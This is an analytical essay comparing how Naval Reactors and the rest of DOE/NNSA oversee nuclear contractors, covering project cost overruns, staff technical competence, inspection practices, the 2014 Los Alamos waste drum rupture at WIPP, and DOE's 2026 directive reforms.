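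One project is a very small sample, and NNSA would look much worse if it were judged only on the worst of its 16 projects. Naval Reactors' next large project, a new facility for examining fuel and reactor components, has an estimate of $3.2 billion and has kept its original completion date of September 2036. But it has no baseline yet, and its first cost range, $1.6 billion to $5 billion, was wide enough to be easy to stay within. These figures make it very hard to argue that Naval Reactors is better at construction than the rest of NNSA, though they don't prove that it is worse.

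### The Hanford Waste Treatment Plant

The cleanup office's Waste Treatment Plant at Hanford is the most expensive construction project at the weapons sites. It is meant to turn part of Hanford's 54 million gallons of tank waste into glass. In August 2025 the office put the plant's cost at $18.5 billion, which is $1.7 billion more than in 2022 and about four times the latest estimate for the naval project. The completion date had slipped by more than four years, to September 2027.

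The plant has two main parts, one for waste with relatively low radioactivity and one for high-level waste. The $18.5 billion covers the first part but only the design of the second. Officials told GAO that building and starting up the high-level part could cost up to $14 billion more, which would bring the total to about $32.5 billion.

The low-activity part now works. The cleanup office approved a third change to its baseline in 2023, finished construction in September 2025 and began treating waste the following month. The high-level facility is still in early design. Under an agreement with its regulators, the office plans to complete 90% of the design by 2027 and then discuss a construction timetable with Washington State.

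It is also unclear how much of the waste needs to be turned into glass. GAO estimates that DOE could save up to $210 billion by setting the remaining low-activity waste in grout, a cement-like material. GAO also recommended that DOE pause construction of the high-level facility while reassessing how much waste the facility would have to treat, but DOE disagreed. In August 2026, DOE and its contractors held a public meeting on permit changes for a strategy that combines glass and grout, according to Hanford Site's *Event Calendar*. If a cheaper method would work for much of the waste, some of the plant's cost comes from the choice of technology, and better supervision of the builders would not have prevented it.

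The cleanup office has done much better on smaller jobs. It finished six of the projects that GAO reviewed in 2022, five of them early and under budget. Together those five cost $860 million, 18% less than the original estimates of $1,048 million. Two of them built storage units for treated waste at Savannah River, where the office has been building such units in series. The sixth project, the demolition of a plutonium plant at Hanford, cost $204 million instead of $73 million and finished more than three years late.

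### Demolishing old naval reactors

Naval Reactors has concluded that the cleanup office can demolish disused facilities more cheaply than it can itself. In 2019 it agreed to fund the office to do this work at its four sites. The first large job was demolishing the Idaho prototype plant for the first nuclear submarine. The demolition cost about $117 million, compared with Naval Reactors' estimate of $870 million, according to GAO's *Environmental Liabilities* (2026).

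The real saving is probably smaller than those numbers suggest. Naval Reactors describes its estimates of cleanup liabilities as upper limits, and says the one it used here does not directly show what it would have spent doing the work itself. But even if the true cost had been half the estimate, the cleanup office would have done the job for little more than a quarter of it.

Naval Reactors expects the 19 projects to cost about $1 billion in total instead of $5.8 billion. At its earlier rate of spending, the work would have taken more than a century. The cleanup office plans to finish by 2035, but Naval Reactors may be short of money for the last few years and doubts that every project will be complete by then.

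Most of the expected saving comes from the cleanup office's experienced contractors and large volume of similar work. In Idaho, the office already had a demolition workforce at the national laboratory and could add the naval projects to an existing contract. Its contractor also repaired an old 125-ton crane, which avoided an expensive long-term rental.

Another reason is that the cleanup office is less strict. It adjusts its precautions to the type and location of the contamination in each part of a building. When Naval Reactors did its own demolition, it could require workers to remove particular sources of radioactivity before they knocked anything down. Its officials told GAO that this approach suits a facility still in use but was inefficient and costly for one awaiting demolition. The strictness behind Naval Reactors' good radiation record therefore isn't always worth the money.

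### Reactor plants and the 2005 rating

Naval Reactors' record looks much better on reactors, its main product. The Navy operates 78 nuclear-powered vessels, more than 40% of its major warships. The reactors in its newest attack submarines should last the ships' full 33 years without refuelling.

In 2005 the White House budget office rated Naval Reactors "Effective". It gave the programme full marks for purpose, planning and management, and 92% for results, according to *Detailed Information on the National Nuclear Security Administration*. Development of the reactor for the Virginia-class submarine had finished on schedule in fiscal year 2004. Design of the next aircraft carrier's reactor plant met its completion target exactly in every year from 2003 to 2007, rising from 55% to 80% complete. The prototype reactors were available for use at least 91% of the time in each of those years, against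 a target of 90%.

This evidence is useful, but there are reasons to be cautious about it. Naval Reactors seems to have drafted much of the assessment, which often refers to the programme as "we". Judging how much of a design is complete is partly subjective, and it is a little suspicious that a large engineering project matched its target exactly five years running. For another new reactor core, the assessment gives two different design targets for 2007, 46% in one place and 100% in another.

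The budget office also gave full marks for independent evaluation, although its explanation mainly describes Naval Reactors' internal reviews and the audits that the programme's two laboratories performed on each other. GAO criticised the same kind of arrangement on the spent fuel project in 2024. The assessment cites outside checks elsewhere, including Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews of reactor safety and audits by DOE's inspector general that found no problems in the programme's accounts.

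A larger gap is that the assessment has no figures comparing any reactor plant's cost with its original budget. It supports the view that Naval Reactors designs reactors on time, but it can't show whether the program does so cheaply.

Naval Reactors' advantage therefore does not appear to extend to large construction projects. It may come from repeatedly designing the same kind of machine, or from having government engineers who know that machine well enough to overrule a contractor. Neither would help much with a one-off building where a company three contracts removed from headquarters did the foundation work. The spent fuel project and the Uranium Processing Facility went wrong in similar ways. On both projects, the site contractor could not control its subcontractors, and the government office did not step in soon enough to prevent billions of dollars in extra costs.

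## Technical competence of the government staff

Naval Reactors' record is strongest on reactors, the machines its own engineers know best. Steven Krahn wrote in *Naval Reactors (NR)* (1996) that the way the office selects and trains those engineers was arguably even more central to its success than its strict standards and attention to detail. Krahn had worked at Naval Reactors headquarters from 1979 to 1983 and was a senior official on the Safety Board's staff when he published the paper.

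### Technical direction and management oversight

Krahn contrasted Naval Reactors' technical direction with the management oversight that DOE and its predecessors practised. Suppose a contractor wants to use a different alloy in a reactor valve. Under technical direction, a government engineer who understands how the alloy corrodes approves or rejects the change. Under management oversight, officials check that the contractor has a sound procedure for approving such changes and has followed it. They will miss the error if the contractor follows the procedure but misjudges the corrosion.

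According to Krahn, Naval Reactors believed that technical direction required government engineers as capable as the contractor's best. Weaker engineers cannot judge a proposal on its merits, so they come to depend on the contractor's recommendations. They also cannot tell where the contractor's staff are weak, so they cannot make the contractor address those weaknesses.

In *An Assessment Concerning Safety at Defense Nuclear Facilities* (1996), which includes Krahn's paper as an appendix, Safety Board member John Crawford expected contractors to send their best people to their most demanding customers. A government office with weak engineers would therefore tend to get a weaker contractor team as well.

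Strong government engineers can also weaken oversight if they start doing the contractor's design work. Crawford described reviewers who find fault with a poor design and suggest improvements, which the contractor adopts, until the reviewers are in effect part of its design team. They can then no longer review the design objectively, and the contractor has no reason to get better. Crawford wanted the government to take such problems to the contractor's senior managers instead of solving them itself.

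Crawford traced DOE's approach to the Atomic Energy Commission. Its first chairman, David Lilienthal, believed strongly in decentralisation, and the Commission left most technical matters to its laboratories and industrial contractors. Government staff mostly handled contracts, budgets and administration, so the Commission did not develop enough engineering staff of its own to direct the work.

### How an engineer gained authority at Naval Reactors

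Krahn's description of a career at headquarters is 30 years old, and some details may have changed. Officers who wanted to work there had to be in the top tenth of their class at a reputable school. Senior staff then interviewed each candidate three times, and might ask the candidate to solve a calculus problem or explain a principle of thermodynamics. The admiral in charge held a final interview and made the decision.

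The interviewers looked above all for intelligence, common sense and forcefulness. Interviews showed much better than academic records whether candidates could reason through a problem and defend the answer, as staff had to do when a contractor's experts disagreed with them.

In their first six months, new engineers at Naval Reactors took an introductory course on naval nuclear systems, with homework and tests. After six to twelve months at headquarters, they attended the Bettis Reactor Engineering School, which taught a full graduate curriculum in nuclear engineering. For their final project, they designed a naval reactor whose core had to meet a performance specification and shut down safely even with one control rod stuck out. Engineers who have done such calculations can check a contractor's work and question the assumptions behind it. Without them, the government would have to trust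 the contractor's results or pay another company to check them.

The contractor's laboratory ran the school, and its working engineers taught most of the courses. Naval Reactors therefore relied on a contractor for much of the knowledge it used to supervise that contractor. The arrangement kept the teaching up to date, but government engineers may have picked up some of the laboratory's blind spots.

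The engineer next spent three weeks on shift at a prototype reactor and two weeks at a shipyard. This gave the engineer some idea of whether a tired crew could follow a procedure or a welder could reach a pipe, which the government could not learn from calculations.

Back at headquarters, senior engineers reviewed the newcomer's work and asked how each decision would affect the fleet. The first tour lasted two to five years and was in effect a trial. People who did not do well enough had to leave. Those who succeeded eventually received signature authority, the power to approve proposals on behalf of Naval Reactors. They could then approve changes to how the fleet operated its reactors or how contractors built them.

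Signature authority had several levels, and more important decisions required a higher one. This system let the government give a decision to someone who understood the problem. Otherwise, a manager who knew less would have had to sign, or the contractor's recommendation would have passed largely unexamined.

Rickover thought nobody could master a nuclear job in a normal Navy tour of three or four years, so he kept officers longer, which ruined their chances of promotion. Some resigned from the Navy and stayed on as civilians, while others left the programme.

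### The Safety Board's criticism of DOE's staff

In three successive annual reports, the Safety Board called DOE's difficulty in attracting and keeping qualified technical staff the most important safety problem at the weapons sites. In a June 1993 letter from its chairman, the Board formally recommended that DOE make recruiting and keeping exceptional scientists and engineers a primary goal (Conway, 1993). It also recommended that DOE seek permission to fill some key posts outside the normal civil service rules and check whether the people in key jobs were qualified for them. DOE accepted the recommendation in July (Department of Energy, 1993).

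Crawford wrote his 1996 report because he thought far too little had changed since then. The report was his own work, and he said in a covering letter that he was not sending it on behalf of the whole Board.

His clearest example was radiation protection. Contractors at the weapons sites employed more than 3,400 people in this field, and DOE had 44 posts at its ten major sites to oversee them, or one for every 77 contractor employees. Only four of DOE's 44 specialists were certified by the American Board of Health Physics, while the contractors averaged about ten certified specialists at each major site. In a sample of the DOE staff, about a third had no degree or a non-technical one. Most of these figures came from DOE's own oversight office.

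At Hanford, both DOE and its contractor had technically weak staff. Between May 1992 and August 1995 the Board sent DOE at least seven reports that confirmed problems with radiation protection there. In October 1995 the head of DOE's Hanford office acknowledged that most of the contractor's radiological engineers and technicians lacked the education, experience and training to do their jobs without professional support. The same was true of DOE's own staff.

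According to Crawford, DOE had still done nothing effective about the problem by the end of the year. This partly fits Krahn's theory, since weak overseers had left a contractor's weaknesses uncorrected for years. But DOE knew about the problem by then, so a lack of expertise can't fully explain its failure to fix it.

DOE had a good opportunity to improve in 1994, when it hired 950 people for organisations responsible for defence nuclear work. The Board's staff compared the qualifications of 445 of them with the requirements of their jobs and found them only average overall. DOE had picked highly qualified candidates no more often than it would have at random. It filled most of the senior posts by promoting or transferring existing staff. The Board's staff then looked at 470 people hired in the first nine months of 1995, who were no better. These results depend on what the reviewers counted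 as highly qualified, but they suggest that DOE gained little expertise from all this hiring.

DOE could recruit good people when its managers made the effort. In September 1994 the Board criticised Y-12's precautions against accidental nuclear chain reactions. Within about seven months, DOE's office there had added eight people with technical degrees and extensive nuclear experience, which almost doubled the number of its staff with technical degrees. A DOE team that visited in August 1995 found that the office's technical expertise had increased significantly.

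### DOE's reforms and what later reviews found

DOE was slow to carry out the 1993 recommendation. It had planned to finish comparing its staff with the requirements of their jobs by December 1995, but had only just started by then. In June 1999, after DOE had revised its plan, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1999) acknowledged much progress but complained that the last steps were "languishing".

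Energy Secretary Richardson sent the Board a final report in October 1999 (Richardson, 1999). DOE had introduced its first standard technical qualification programme, for about 1,800 federal employees. It had also identified 168 senior posts responsible for safety and reviewed the qualifications of the people who held them. Congress had doubled the number of specialists DOE could hire outside the normal civil service rules to 400, and 30 people had completed a programme for future technical leaders. The Board agreed in November to close the recommendation, according to the Department of Energy's *Recommendation 93-3, Improving DOE Technical Capability in Defense Nuclear Facilities*.

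These were substantial reforms, but DOE's report mostly lists the programmes the department had set up and gives no measure of whether government engineers had become as competent as the contractors'. In reviews they completed that September, several offices had also found that their qualification programmes needed more work.

More than 20 years later, NNSA still had trouble judging its contractors' engineering. In April 2020, at the direction of Congress, an internal team reviewed two programmes to modernise nuclear weapons. It found that NNSA's staff had limited capacity to evaluate the contractors' technical decisions. According to a 2024 GAO report, this left some risks without proper precautions and contributed to the failure of an important electrical component.

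The component failure is the most direct evidence for Krahn's claim, because it ties weak technical supervision to a specific engineering fault. But the team also thought the offices in charge had too few resources, so it is unclear whether NNSA needed better engineers or more of them.

In an internal report from September 2022, NNSA officials recommended that the agency consider giving contractors more authority over operations.

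### Staff numbers

NNSA has known for years that it has too few federal staff. In 2018, NNSA and the government's personnel office estimated that NNSA needed 1,928 full-time posts, 320 more than it had. In 2020, NNSA's evaluation office put the requirement at 2,369 by fiscal year 2026. Congress contributed to the shortage by capping the number of posts from 2014 to 2022, although the cap did not apply to Naval Reactors. NNSA also sometimes requested fewer posts than the cap allowed. In fiscal year 2020, it requested 1,753 when the cap was 1,890.

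Staff numbers rose after Congress removed the cap, then fell by 11.9%, as GAO reported in October 2026. Citing GAO's report, Bureaucracy Times' *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026) reports that NNSA hired 35 people over four quarters while 256 left. The number of staff in occupations that NNSA considers critical to its mission fell from 983 to 849. The field office at Los Alamos lost about 18% of its staff, and the headquarters office for environment, safety and health lost 24%.

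NNSA officials told GAO that they had scaled back some oversight, including of the security of nuclear materials. At one field office, which GAO did not name, the staff who do this work had shrunk by about 40%. An NNSA spokesperson described recent staff reductions as manageable, according to USA Today's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries*. Marvin Adams, who ran NNSA's weapons programmes until January 2025, told the newspaper he was worried that understaffing would delay warhead deliveries.

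The cleanup office has lost an even larger share of its staff. Its workforce fell from 1,272 in fiscal year 2023 to 856 in 2025, little more than half of the 1,515 it needed, according to GAO. Government Executive (2026) reported that 44% of the office's posts for on-site safety representatives were vacant and that only one representative remained at Los Alamos. GAO had already found in 2024 that understaffing at the office had caused delays, cost overruns and workplace accidents, according to Weapons Complex Monitor. At Hanford, the number of federal employees fell from 305 to 209 in one year, according to The Spokesman-Review.

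The table compares these numbers with the size of the contractor workforce.

| Organisation | Federal staff | Contractor workforce | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA, early fiscal year 2025 | 1,991 | About 70,000 | 1 to 35 |
| NNSA, second quarter of fiscal year 2026 | 1,755 | About 70,000 | 1 to 40 |
| Hanford, start of fiscal year 2025 | 305 | About 13,000 | 1 to 43 |
| Hanford, end of fiscal year 2025 | 209 | About 13,000 | 1 to 62 |
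| Naval Reactors, fiscal year 2025 (staff paid by DOE) | 230 | Nearly 8,000 | 1 to 35 |

On these figures, Naval Reactors has no more staff for its size than NNSA had at its peak. But the naval figure leaves out the Naval Reactors staff paid by the Navy, whose number is not in DOE's budget. If there were as many of them as DOE employees, the ratio of government staff to contractor employees would be about 1 to 17. The contractor figure is also incomplete. It covers only Bettis and Knolls, while Naval Reactors also supervises the nuclear work at six shipyards and a company that buys reactor components. Its workload per person could therefore be lighter or heavier than it appears from the table.

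NNSA's ratios are approximate too. They use the same contractor total for both dates, although that total probably changed. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO's count of federal staff excludes those at Savannah River. If the contractor total of 70,000 includes employees at that site, NNSA's real ratio is somewhat better than 1 to 40. GAO's 2024 report left Naval Reactors' staff out of NNSA's numbers because a different budget pays for them, and GAO probably did the same in 2026.

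### Numbers, skill or authority

The staffs differ more in the work they do. Crawford wrote that almost everyone at Naval Reactors' headquarters was an engineer or scientist. At NNSA, fewer than half of federal employees work in mission-critical occupations, which include contract specialists as well as nuclear engineers. There is one such employee for every 82 contractor employees, and the ratio for engineers alone must be worse. Crawford thought that good supervision depended more on competence than on numbers, and he wanted the government to have a small staff of very capable people. But even a capable staff can be too small, as at Los Alamos, where the cleanup office has only one safety representative left to do the work of a whole team.

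Formal authority probably explains less of the difference than technical competence does, because the Atomic Energy Commission's 1951 principles already gave the government plenty of authority. In March 2026, NNSA's field office at Los Alamos used its authority to reject a fire hazard evaluation for a glove box. Someone in the office had to know enough to see that the contractor had not identified the hazards properly. Officials with the same authority but without that knowledge could have approved the document.

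Technical skill therefore seems to matter most, if there are enough staff to examine the work and their managers are willing to overrule a contractor. The skill also has to match the work, since training in reactors was little help with the concrete on the spent fuel project.

Much of the evidence on staff skill comes from people with ties to Naval Reactors. Krahn spent four years there, and Crawford worked at its headquarters from 1952 to 1963. Krahn also helped to organise Crawford's report, so their accounts are not independent. Krahn wrote admiringly of the naval system and gave no data on whether organisations with better engineers have fewer accidents. He mainly argued that Naval Reactors had unusually good staff and an unusually good record, and that the staff were a large part of the reason for that record.

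Other reviewers shared their criticism of DOE, and Conway attached several examples to his 1993 letter. In a review published in 1981, after the Three Mile Island accident, DOE itself found that its headquarters and field offices had too few highly competent technical people. In 1987 a National Research Council committee found that DOE relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety concerns, partly because its own staff were much less capable and experienced. So there is strong evidence that DOE's staff were too weak, but much less evidence that Naval Reactors' methods would have made the weapons sites safer.

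Some critics who thought DOE supervised its contractors too closely also thought it lacked technical expertise. In 1995 a task force under Robert Galvin accused the department of excessive oversight and micromanagement of its laboratories, and Crawford feared that people would treat this as a reason to leave contractors alone. But the task force also thought DOE's root problem was the lack of a high-quality technical review capability at a senior level. Weak technical staff may have been one cause of the micromanagement, since an official who can't judge a design can still demand more paperwork about it.

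## Inspections, incident reports and correction of faults

Even capable government engineers can only correct faults that somebody finds and reports. GAO's 1991 review of Naval Reactors described in detail how the programme found small faults and made its contractors fix them.

### A small fault at a naval prototype

During routine maintenance at one of the prototype reactors, a worker entered the reactor space without a pocket dosimeter, a pencil-sized tube that shows how much radiation the wearer has received so far. The worker was wearing the main dosimeter, which staff analyse later, and it showed no exposure. The site still issued an incident report, because the worker had broken a procedure.

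Each incident report described the event in detail. Officials from the contractor and Naval Reactors reviewed it and had to agree on how to prevent a repeat, and the report stayed open until the contractor had finished the work. Staff had to report the slightest departure from normal conditions, including administrative and training problems. One report concerned a student who removed the wrong fuses and caused the reactor to shut down automatically. Another concerned an employee who got a mild electric shock from a vending machine. Each operating prototype averaged roughly one report a week.

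Sometimes a government representative found a fault before the contractor did. At Knolls, staff from Naval Reactors' field office inspected the work every day and filled out a report on each deficiency. The manager responsible then had one week to say what the laboratory would do about it. After a formal audit, the contractor had to propose a correction for each finding and get the field office to approve it. The field office then checked that the contractor had carried it out.

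According to Krahn, the head of each field office was an experienced engineer from headquarters who had first trained as an assistant in the field. The representatives monitored whether contractors followed headquarters' technical directives. Engineers competed for these posts, and most of Naval Reactors' top managers had held one. The posts were temporary, and someone who did well could expect a senior job back at headquarters.

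The table lists the main government checks that GAO described. Contractors carried out many more of their own.

| Check | Who did it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of daily work at Knolls | Field office | Every day |
| Three-hour observation of a Knolls prototype | Field office | Two reactors a week |
| 36-hour continuous observation of the prototypes | Field office | Every quarter |
| Formal safety, health and environmental audits | Field offices | 919 from January 1988 to December 1990 |
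| Broad audits by senior staff | Headquarters | 28 from January 1988 to November 1990 |

Some of the three-hour visits were unannounced and could happen on any of the three shifts. Inspectors gave half a day's notice when they wanted to review documents, so that staff had time to find them. Each 36-hour observation focused on one subject, such as training or maintenance, and let inspectors see night work and shift changes that an audit during office hours would miss.

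Headquarters sent between four and 20 senior people to each of its audits. Every prototype had a reactor safety examination every two years, in which the visiting team tested the operators' knowledge, ran emergency drills and inspected equipment. Other teams spent a week reviewing a site's radiological controls or checked how the laboratories handled nuclear fuel.

GAO read all the formal audit reports on safety, health and the environment from January 1988 to July 1990. Every report listed deficiencies, but almost all were minor, and according to the records the contractors corrected them soon afterwards. GAO checked only some cases to confirm that Naval Reactors tracked deficiencies until the contractor fixed them.

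### Why Naval Reactors pursues minor faults

At the Idaho site, GAO asked for a list of all radiological deficiencies recorded in one month of 1989. There were 199, nearly all minor, and according to the list the contractor had corrected every one. Contractor officials at Knolls and Bettis said they concentrated on minor deficiencies to avoid major ones.

There are good reasons to think that reporting and correcting small faults works. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to learn much from, and the prototypes had never had one. Small faults are common enough to show which procedures confuse people and who needs more training. They can also remove a protection that nobody needs that day but might need on another. The worker without a pocket dosimeter came to no harm, but would have needed it if the radiation in the reactor space had been unexpectedly strong.

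Naval Reactors' contractors also learned from faults at other organisations. Between January 1988 and August 1990, Bettis reviewed 360 Nuclear Regulatory Commission documents about component problems at commercial power plants and found that 30 were relevant to its own reactors.

The approach did not, however, prevent the mishandling of asbestos at the Kesselring Site in 1986. GAO's audit counts start in 1988, so they don't show how often anyone had inspected that work.

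### How the wrong absorbent got into a Los Alamos waste drum

On 14 February 2014, a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, DOE's underground repository near Carlsbad, New Mexico. It was the laboratory's most serious recent failure of this kind, and it began with one word in a procedure. The accident released radioactive material into the environment and contaminated 21 people at a low level, according to DOE's *WIPP TAT Fact Sheet* (2015). The repository, the country's only operating one for this type of defence waste, closed indefinitely, which delayed cleanup at other DOE sites.

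The drum contained nitrate salts, which are oxidisers, meaning that they help other materials burn. Workers at Los Alamos added an absorbent to such waste when they repacked it. The laboratory had previously used a carbon-based polymer, but in March 2012 it put all processing of the salt waste on hold. DOE Office of Inspector General's *Remediation of Selected Transuranic Waste Drums at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2014) reconstructs what happened next:

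- In May 2012, a group of waste specialists called the Difficult Waste Team wrote a technical paper that named kitty litter or zeolite clay as an acceptable absorbent. Both are normally made of minerals, which do not burn.
- In July, the laboratory decided to revise its repacking procedure to match the paper.
- In August, the revised procedure told workers to use "organic" kitty litter, which is made from plant material and can react with nitrates.
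- In March 2013, the laboratory added a step for neutralising liquids but did not specify which neutraliser to use.
- In September 2013, workers started using an acid neutraliser with an ingredient that reacts strongly with oxidisers.

The person who revised the procedure said they had never received the technical paper or the laboratory's decision. They had relied on handwritten notes that called for an organic absorbent. Energy Solutions, the subcontractor involved in repacking the drums, said the Difficult Waste Team had verbally approved organic litter at a meeting. A team member denied this and did not believe anyone had used the word "organic".

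Several groups at the laboratory then reviewed the procedure, including industrial hygiene, quality assurance, engineering and radiation protection. They approved an instruction to use "an organic absorbent (Kitty Litter/Zeolite)", although zeolite is not organic. The laboratory did not require a specialist to check the change for chemical reactions. An official explained that the signature page often already listed the departments that usually reviewed procedures.

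The laboratory's environmental reviewers focused on permit compliance, and they missed a problem there too. In July 2014, DOE and the contractor reported that the waste treatment had gone beyond what the permit allowed. Nobody carried out the required review of the neutraliser's ingredients. Its safety data sheet listed no incompatible materials but included an instruction to check the data sheets of the chemicals used with it.

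### What the local DOE offices knew

A member of the Difficult Waste Team told the DOE Office of Inspector General that in 2012 the laboratory and DOE's field offices at Los Alamos and Carlsbad all received notice to stop using the polymer, because mixing organic materials with nitrates could be dangerous. Laboratory officials could produce an email ordering the hold on processing, but no record of why the polymer was dropped. If the team member was right, both DOE field offices had heard about the hazard well before the accident, though they may not have known that the new procedure had brought it back.

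A DOE project responsible for certifying waste for the repository had another chance to notice the problem. In September 2012 it received the revised procedure and used it to update its records, but they continued to describe the absorbent as "kitty litter (clay)". Laboratory officials said that the project raised no concerns. Its agreement with the laboratory didn't require it to reply when told about a change.

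Naval Reactors' field offices had to approve a contractor's planned correction after an audit. Los Alamos could send DOE's certification project a changed procedure and proceed without a reply. Approval would have helped only if the approver understood the chemistry, but the hazard was not obscure, since the Environmental Protection Agency had published a case study in 2000 warning that mixing oxidisers with organic solvents was inherently hazardous.

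The laboratory had also agreed with New Mexico to ship 3,706 cubic metres of waste by the end of June 2014, and it had shipped 90% by the time work stopped. Finishing on time was vital to its hopes of renegotiating other cleanup deadlines. The Inspector General did not name the June deadline as a cause, but stopping to question a procedure would have made it harder to meet.

### What the investigations concluded

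The Inspector General's alert came out in September 2014, before investigators had confirmed what caused the release. In March 2015, a technical team set up by DOE concluded that the radiation came from a single drum, which had burst when its chemically incompatible contents reacted.

DOE's Accident Investigation Board faulted the laboratory's contractor for using the wrong absorbent. It also faulted the field offices at Los Alamos and Carlsbad for failing to ensure that the laboratory had adequate hazard controls and a rigorous way of reviewing its procedures. DOE also investigated an underground fire that had occurred at the repository nine days before the release. It found that the repository contractor's system for checking its own work was ineffective, and that the Carlsbad office's oversight was too.

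DOE managers accepted the DOE Office of Inspector General's findings. The Energy Secretary ordered a plan to move the cleanup of old waste at Los Alamos from NNSA to the cleanup office. The move put the work under an office that specialised in it, but that office still needed enough people on site to check it.

### Contractors that check their own work

DOE relies heavily on what it calls contractor assurance systems, in which the contractor audits its own work, records the faults it finds, tracks the corrections and reports the results to DOE. The DOE field office assesses how well the system works and does some of its own checks. If the office trusts the contractor's results, it can spend less time inspecting the work directly.

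DOE has practical reasons for having contractors audit their own work. NNSA has too few federal staff to watch everything, and the people who do a job are often the first to notice that something is wrong. But a contractor can miss the same problems when it audits its work as when it plans it. If nobody at the laboratory thinks a change needs a chemist, an internal auditor may only confirm that the usual departments have signed.

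Naval Reactors' contractors also checked their own work. GAO found that they conducted audits at almost every level of their organisations, and the list of 199 deficiencies in Idaho came from a contractor's records. The important difference is that Naval Reactors' own staff also inspected the work, often without warning, so the government did not have to rely on the contractors' results alone.

The spent fuel project was the exception. Recording faults achieves little unless someone makes the contractor fix them, and some corrections there were long overdue. Contractors also did most of the project's routine audits.

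### Too much oversight and too little

Many people who run DOE's laboratories complain of the opposite problem, that the department supervises them in too much detail. In March 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued an order on laboratory efficiency, published in DOE's *Secretary Wright Acts to Remove Red Tape, Accelerate Mission Execution*. He said reforming DOE's permitting rules would speed up improvements to the laboratories' infrastructure and save taxpayers money.

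According to Fox News, laboratory leaders told Wright that a building could cost them 60% more than it would cost an ordinary business across the street. That figure is hard to assess because it came from people who wanted fewer rules and came without a breakdown of the extra cost. Steven Ashby, director of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, said the order was the most substantive and quickest improvement to laboratory operations in his years with DOE. Wright thought more expensive rules were sensible at sites that handle plutonium pits or other dangerous technologies, but he objected to holding other laboratories to the same standard.

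Both complaints can be true, since DOE could be too strict about an office building and not strict enough about nitrate salts. The burst drum shows that both problems can affect the same piece of work. At least five groups at Los Alamos reviewed the procedure, which must have taken a fair amount of time, but nobody had the job of checking whether the ingredients would react. Another general review would have added paperwork without making the drum much safer, while one competent chemist could have done more good than several of the existing reviewers.

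Accidents also tend to produce more reviews. After the drum burst, the DOE Office of Inspector General sensibly recommended that the laboratory have people with a chemistry background review its procedures and give procedure writers the relevant technical papers. It also suggested that the laboratory consider telling two other waste organisations about every change to its waste procedures. That might catch another bad absorbent, but it would also give those organisations many harmless changes to read. If DOE keeps adding such requirements and rarely removes any, its staff can spend more time on oversight while paying less attention to the worst hazards.

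### DOE's 2026 changes to its directives

DOE has recently tried to reduce the number of requirements. Its directives set out how laboratories and plants must operate, and many appear in the operating contracts. On 13 August 2026, DOE released the results of the first phase of a review, in which it revised or cancelled about 58 directives. Of these, 34 were in the contract for one DOE laboratory in California, according to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026). The review was previously called Project Velocity, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026).

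DOE's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) described the old requirements as outdated and duplicative. The department wanted scientists, engineers and technicians to spend more time on research and production. Berkeley Lab said that laboratory leaders and subject experts had contributed to the review, and that the changes did not weaken DOE's commitment to safety.

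According to *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives* (Edwards, 2026), DOE also said that the reforms built on more than 30 years of recommendations from GAO, Congress, the National Academies and others. But over the same period reviewers also criticised DOE's weak technical staff, a problem that cutting directives does not directly address.

DOE's announcement also lacked detail. MyChesCo's *Energy Department Cuts Lab Rules in Operations Overhaul* noted that the department did not say in its release which directives it was changing or how it expected the changes to affect costs and staffing. Outsiders can read the new directives on DOE's website, but without an estimate of how much time the old ones took up, it will be hard to tell whether the reform has succeeded.

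The timing adds to the uncertainty, because NNSA and the cleanup office have both lost many staff and the Safety Board has paused its weekly public reports. Cutting trivial requirements could free the remaining federal employees to concentrate on dangerous work, but it could also leave DOE relying even more on contractors to check themselves. The result will depend on which reviews DOE drops. At Los Alamos, it could probably have dropped some of the general reviews of the waste procedure at little risk, as long as it made sure a chemist checked the procedure.

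### Whether many recorded faults are a good sign

GAO thought the 199 deficiencies recorded in one month in Idaho showed how thorough the audits were. The number could also have reflected careless work, but GAO's interpretation seems right, since most of the faults were trivial, the contractor reported correcting them all, and GAO found no serious radiological problem when it examined the sites itself.

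A low number of reported problems can be a bad sign. Los Alamos adopted the procedure with the organic litter in August 2012 and did not halt the work until May 2014. For more than a year, its records showed little sign of a problem. By September 2014, 713 drums of nitrate salt waste were in storage, 508 of them already at the repository. Not all of them necessarily contained the same mixture as the drum that burst, but the laboratory was reclassifying hundreds of similar drums as potentially ignitable or corrosive.

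Managers can also make a count of reported faults useless by judging departments on it. If they criticise a department for recording many faults, its staff can improve the figure by reporting fewer. Naval Reactors seems to have avoided this by making reports routine. When a student operator made a mistake, the usual result was more training.

It is more useful to check whether a recorded fault comes back. Unevaluated fire hazards kept recurring in the glove boxes at Los Alamos, but GAO found no repeat of the 1986 asbestos failure at Knolls.

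GAO did not test whether correcting minor faults prevents major accidents. This would be difficult to test because Naval Reactors also had better-trained staff and simpler reactors than many other nuclear sites. Correcting minor faults is most likely to help when they have the same causes as major accidents, so teaching operators to follow procedures might make a reactor safer.

The Los Alamos drum is some evidence for the theory. The wrong word in the procedure looked like a minor drafting error, and it contradicted the words in brackets right after it. An inspector who routinely queried small discrepancies might have asked about it in August 2012, when the laboratory could still have corrected it by retyping a line.

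## Lines of authority and length of leaders' terms

Nobody at Los Alamos was responsible for checking the chemistry of the waste drum that burst. At Naval Reactors, one official is responsible for reactors from their design to the disposal of their fuel, and serves an eight-year term.

### The director's powers

President Reagan set out the arrangement in Executive Order 12344, which took effect on 1 February 1982, just as Rickover was retiring after more than 30 years in charge. The order's stated purpose was to preserve the structure and practices that the programme already had. Under the text published by the Reagan Library (1982), these are the powers and conditions that matter most for overseeing laboratories:

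- The same person heads the programme in both the Navy and DOE, and must have technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion.
- The director directly supervises Bettis, Knolls, the prototype reactors and the facility that examines spent fuel.
- The director sets and enforces the programme's rules on reactor safety and radiation, including those that protect workers and the public.
- The director has a say in choosing and training the people who supervise, operate and maintain the reactors.
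- The term is eight years. The Energy Secretary and the Navy Secretary can shorten or extend it, but only if they both agree.

A contractor who dislikes one of the director's decisions has few places to appeal. The director is in charge of both reactor design and reactor safety, and holds the program's top post in both the Navy and DOE. The contractor would have to go to the Secretary of either department or to Congress, and the director has direct access to both Secretaries.

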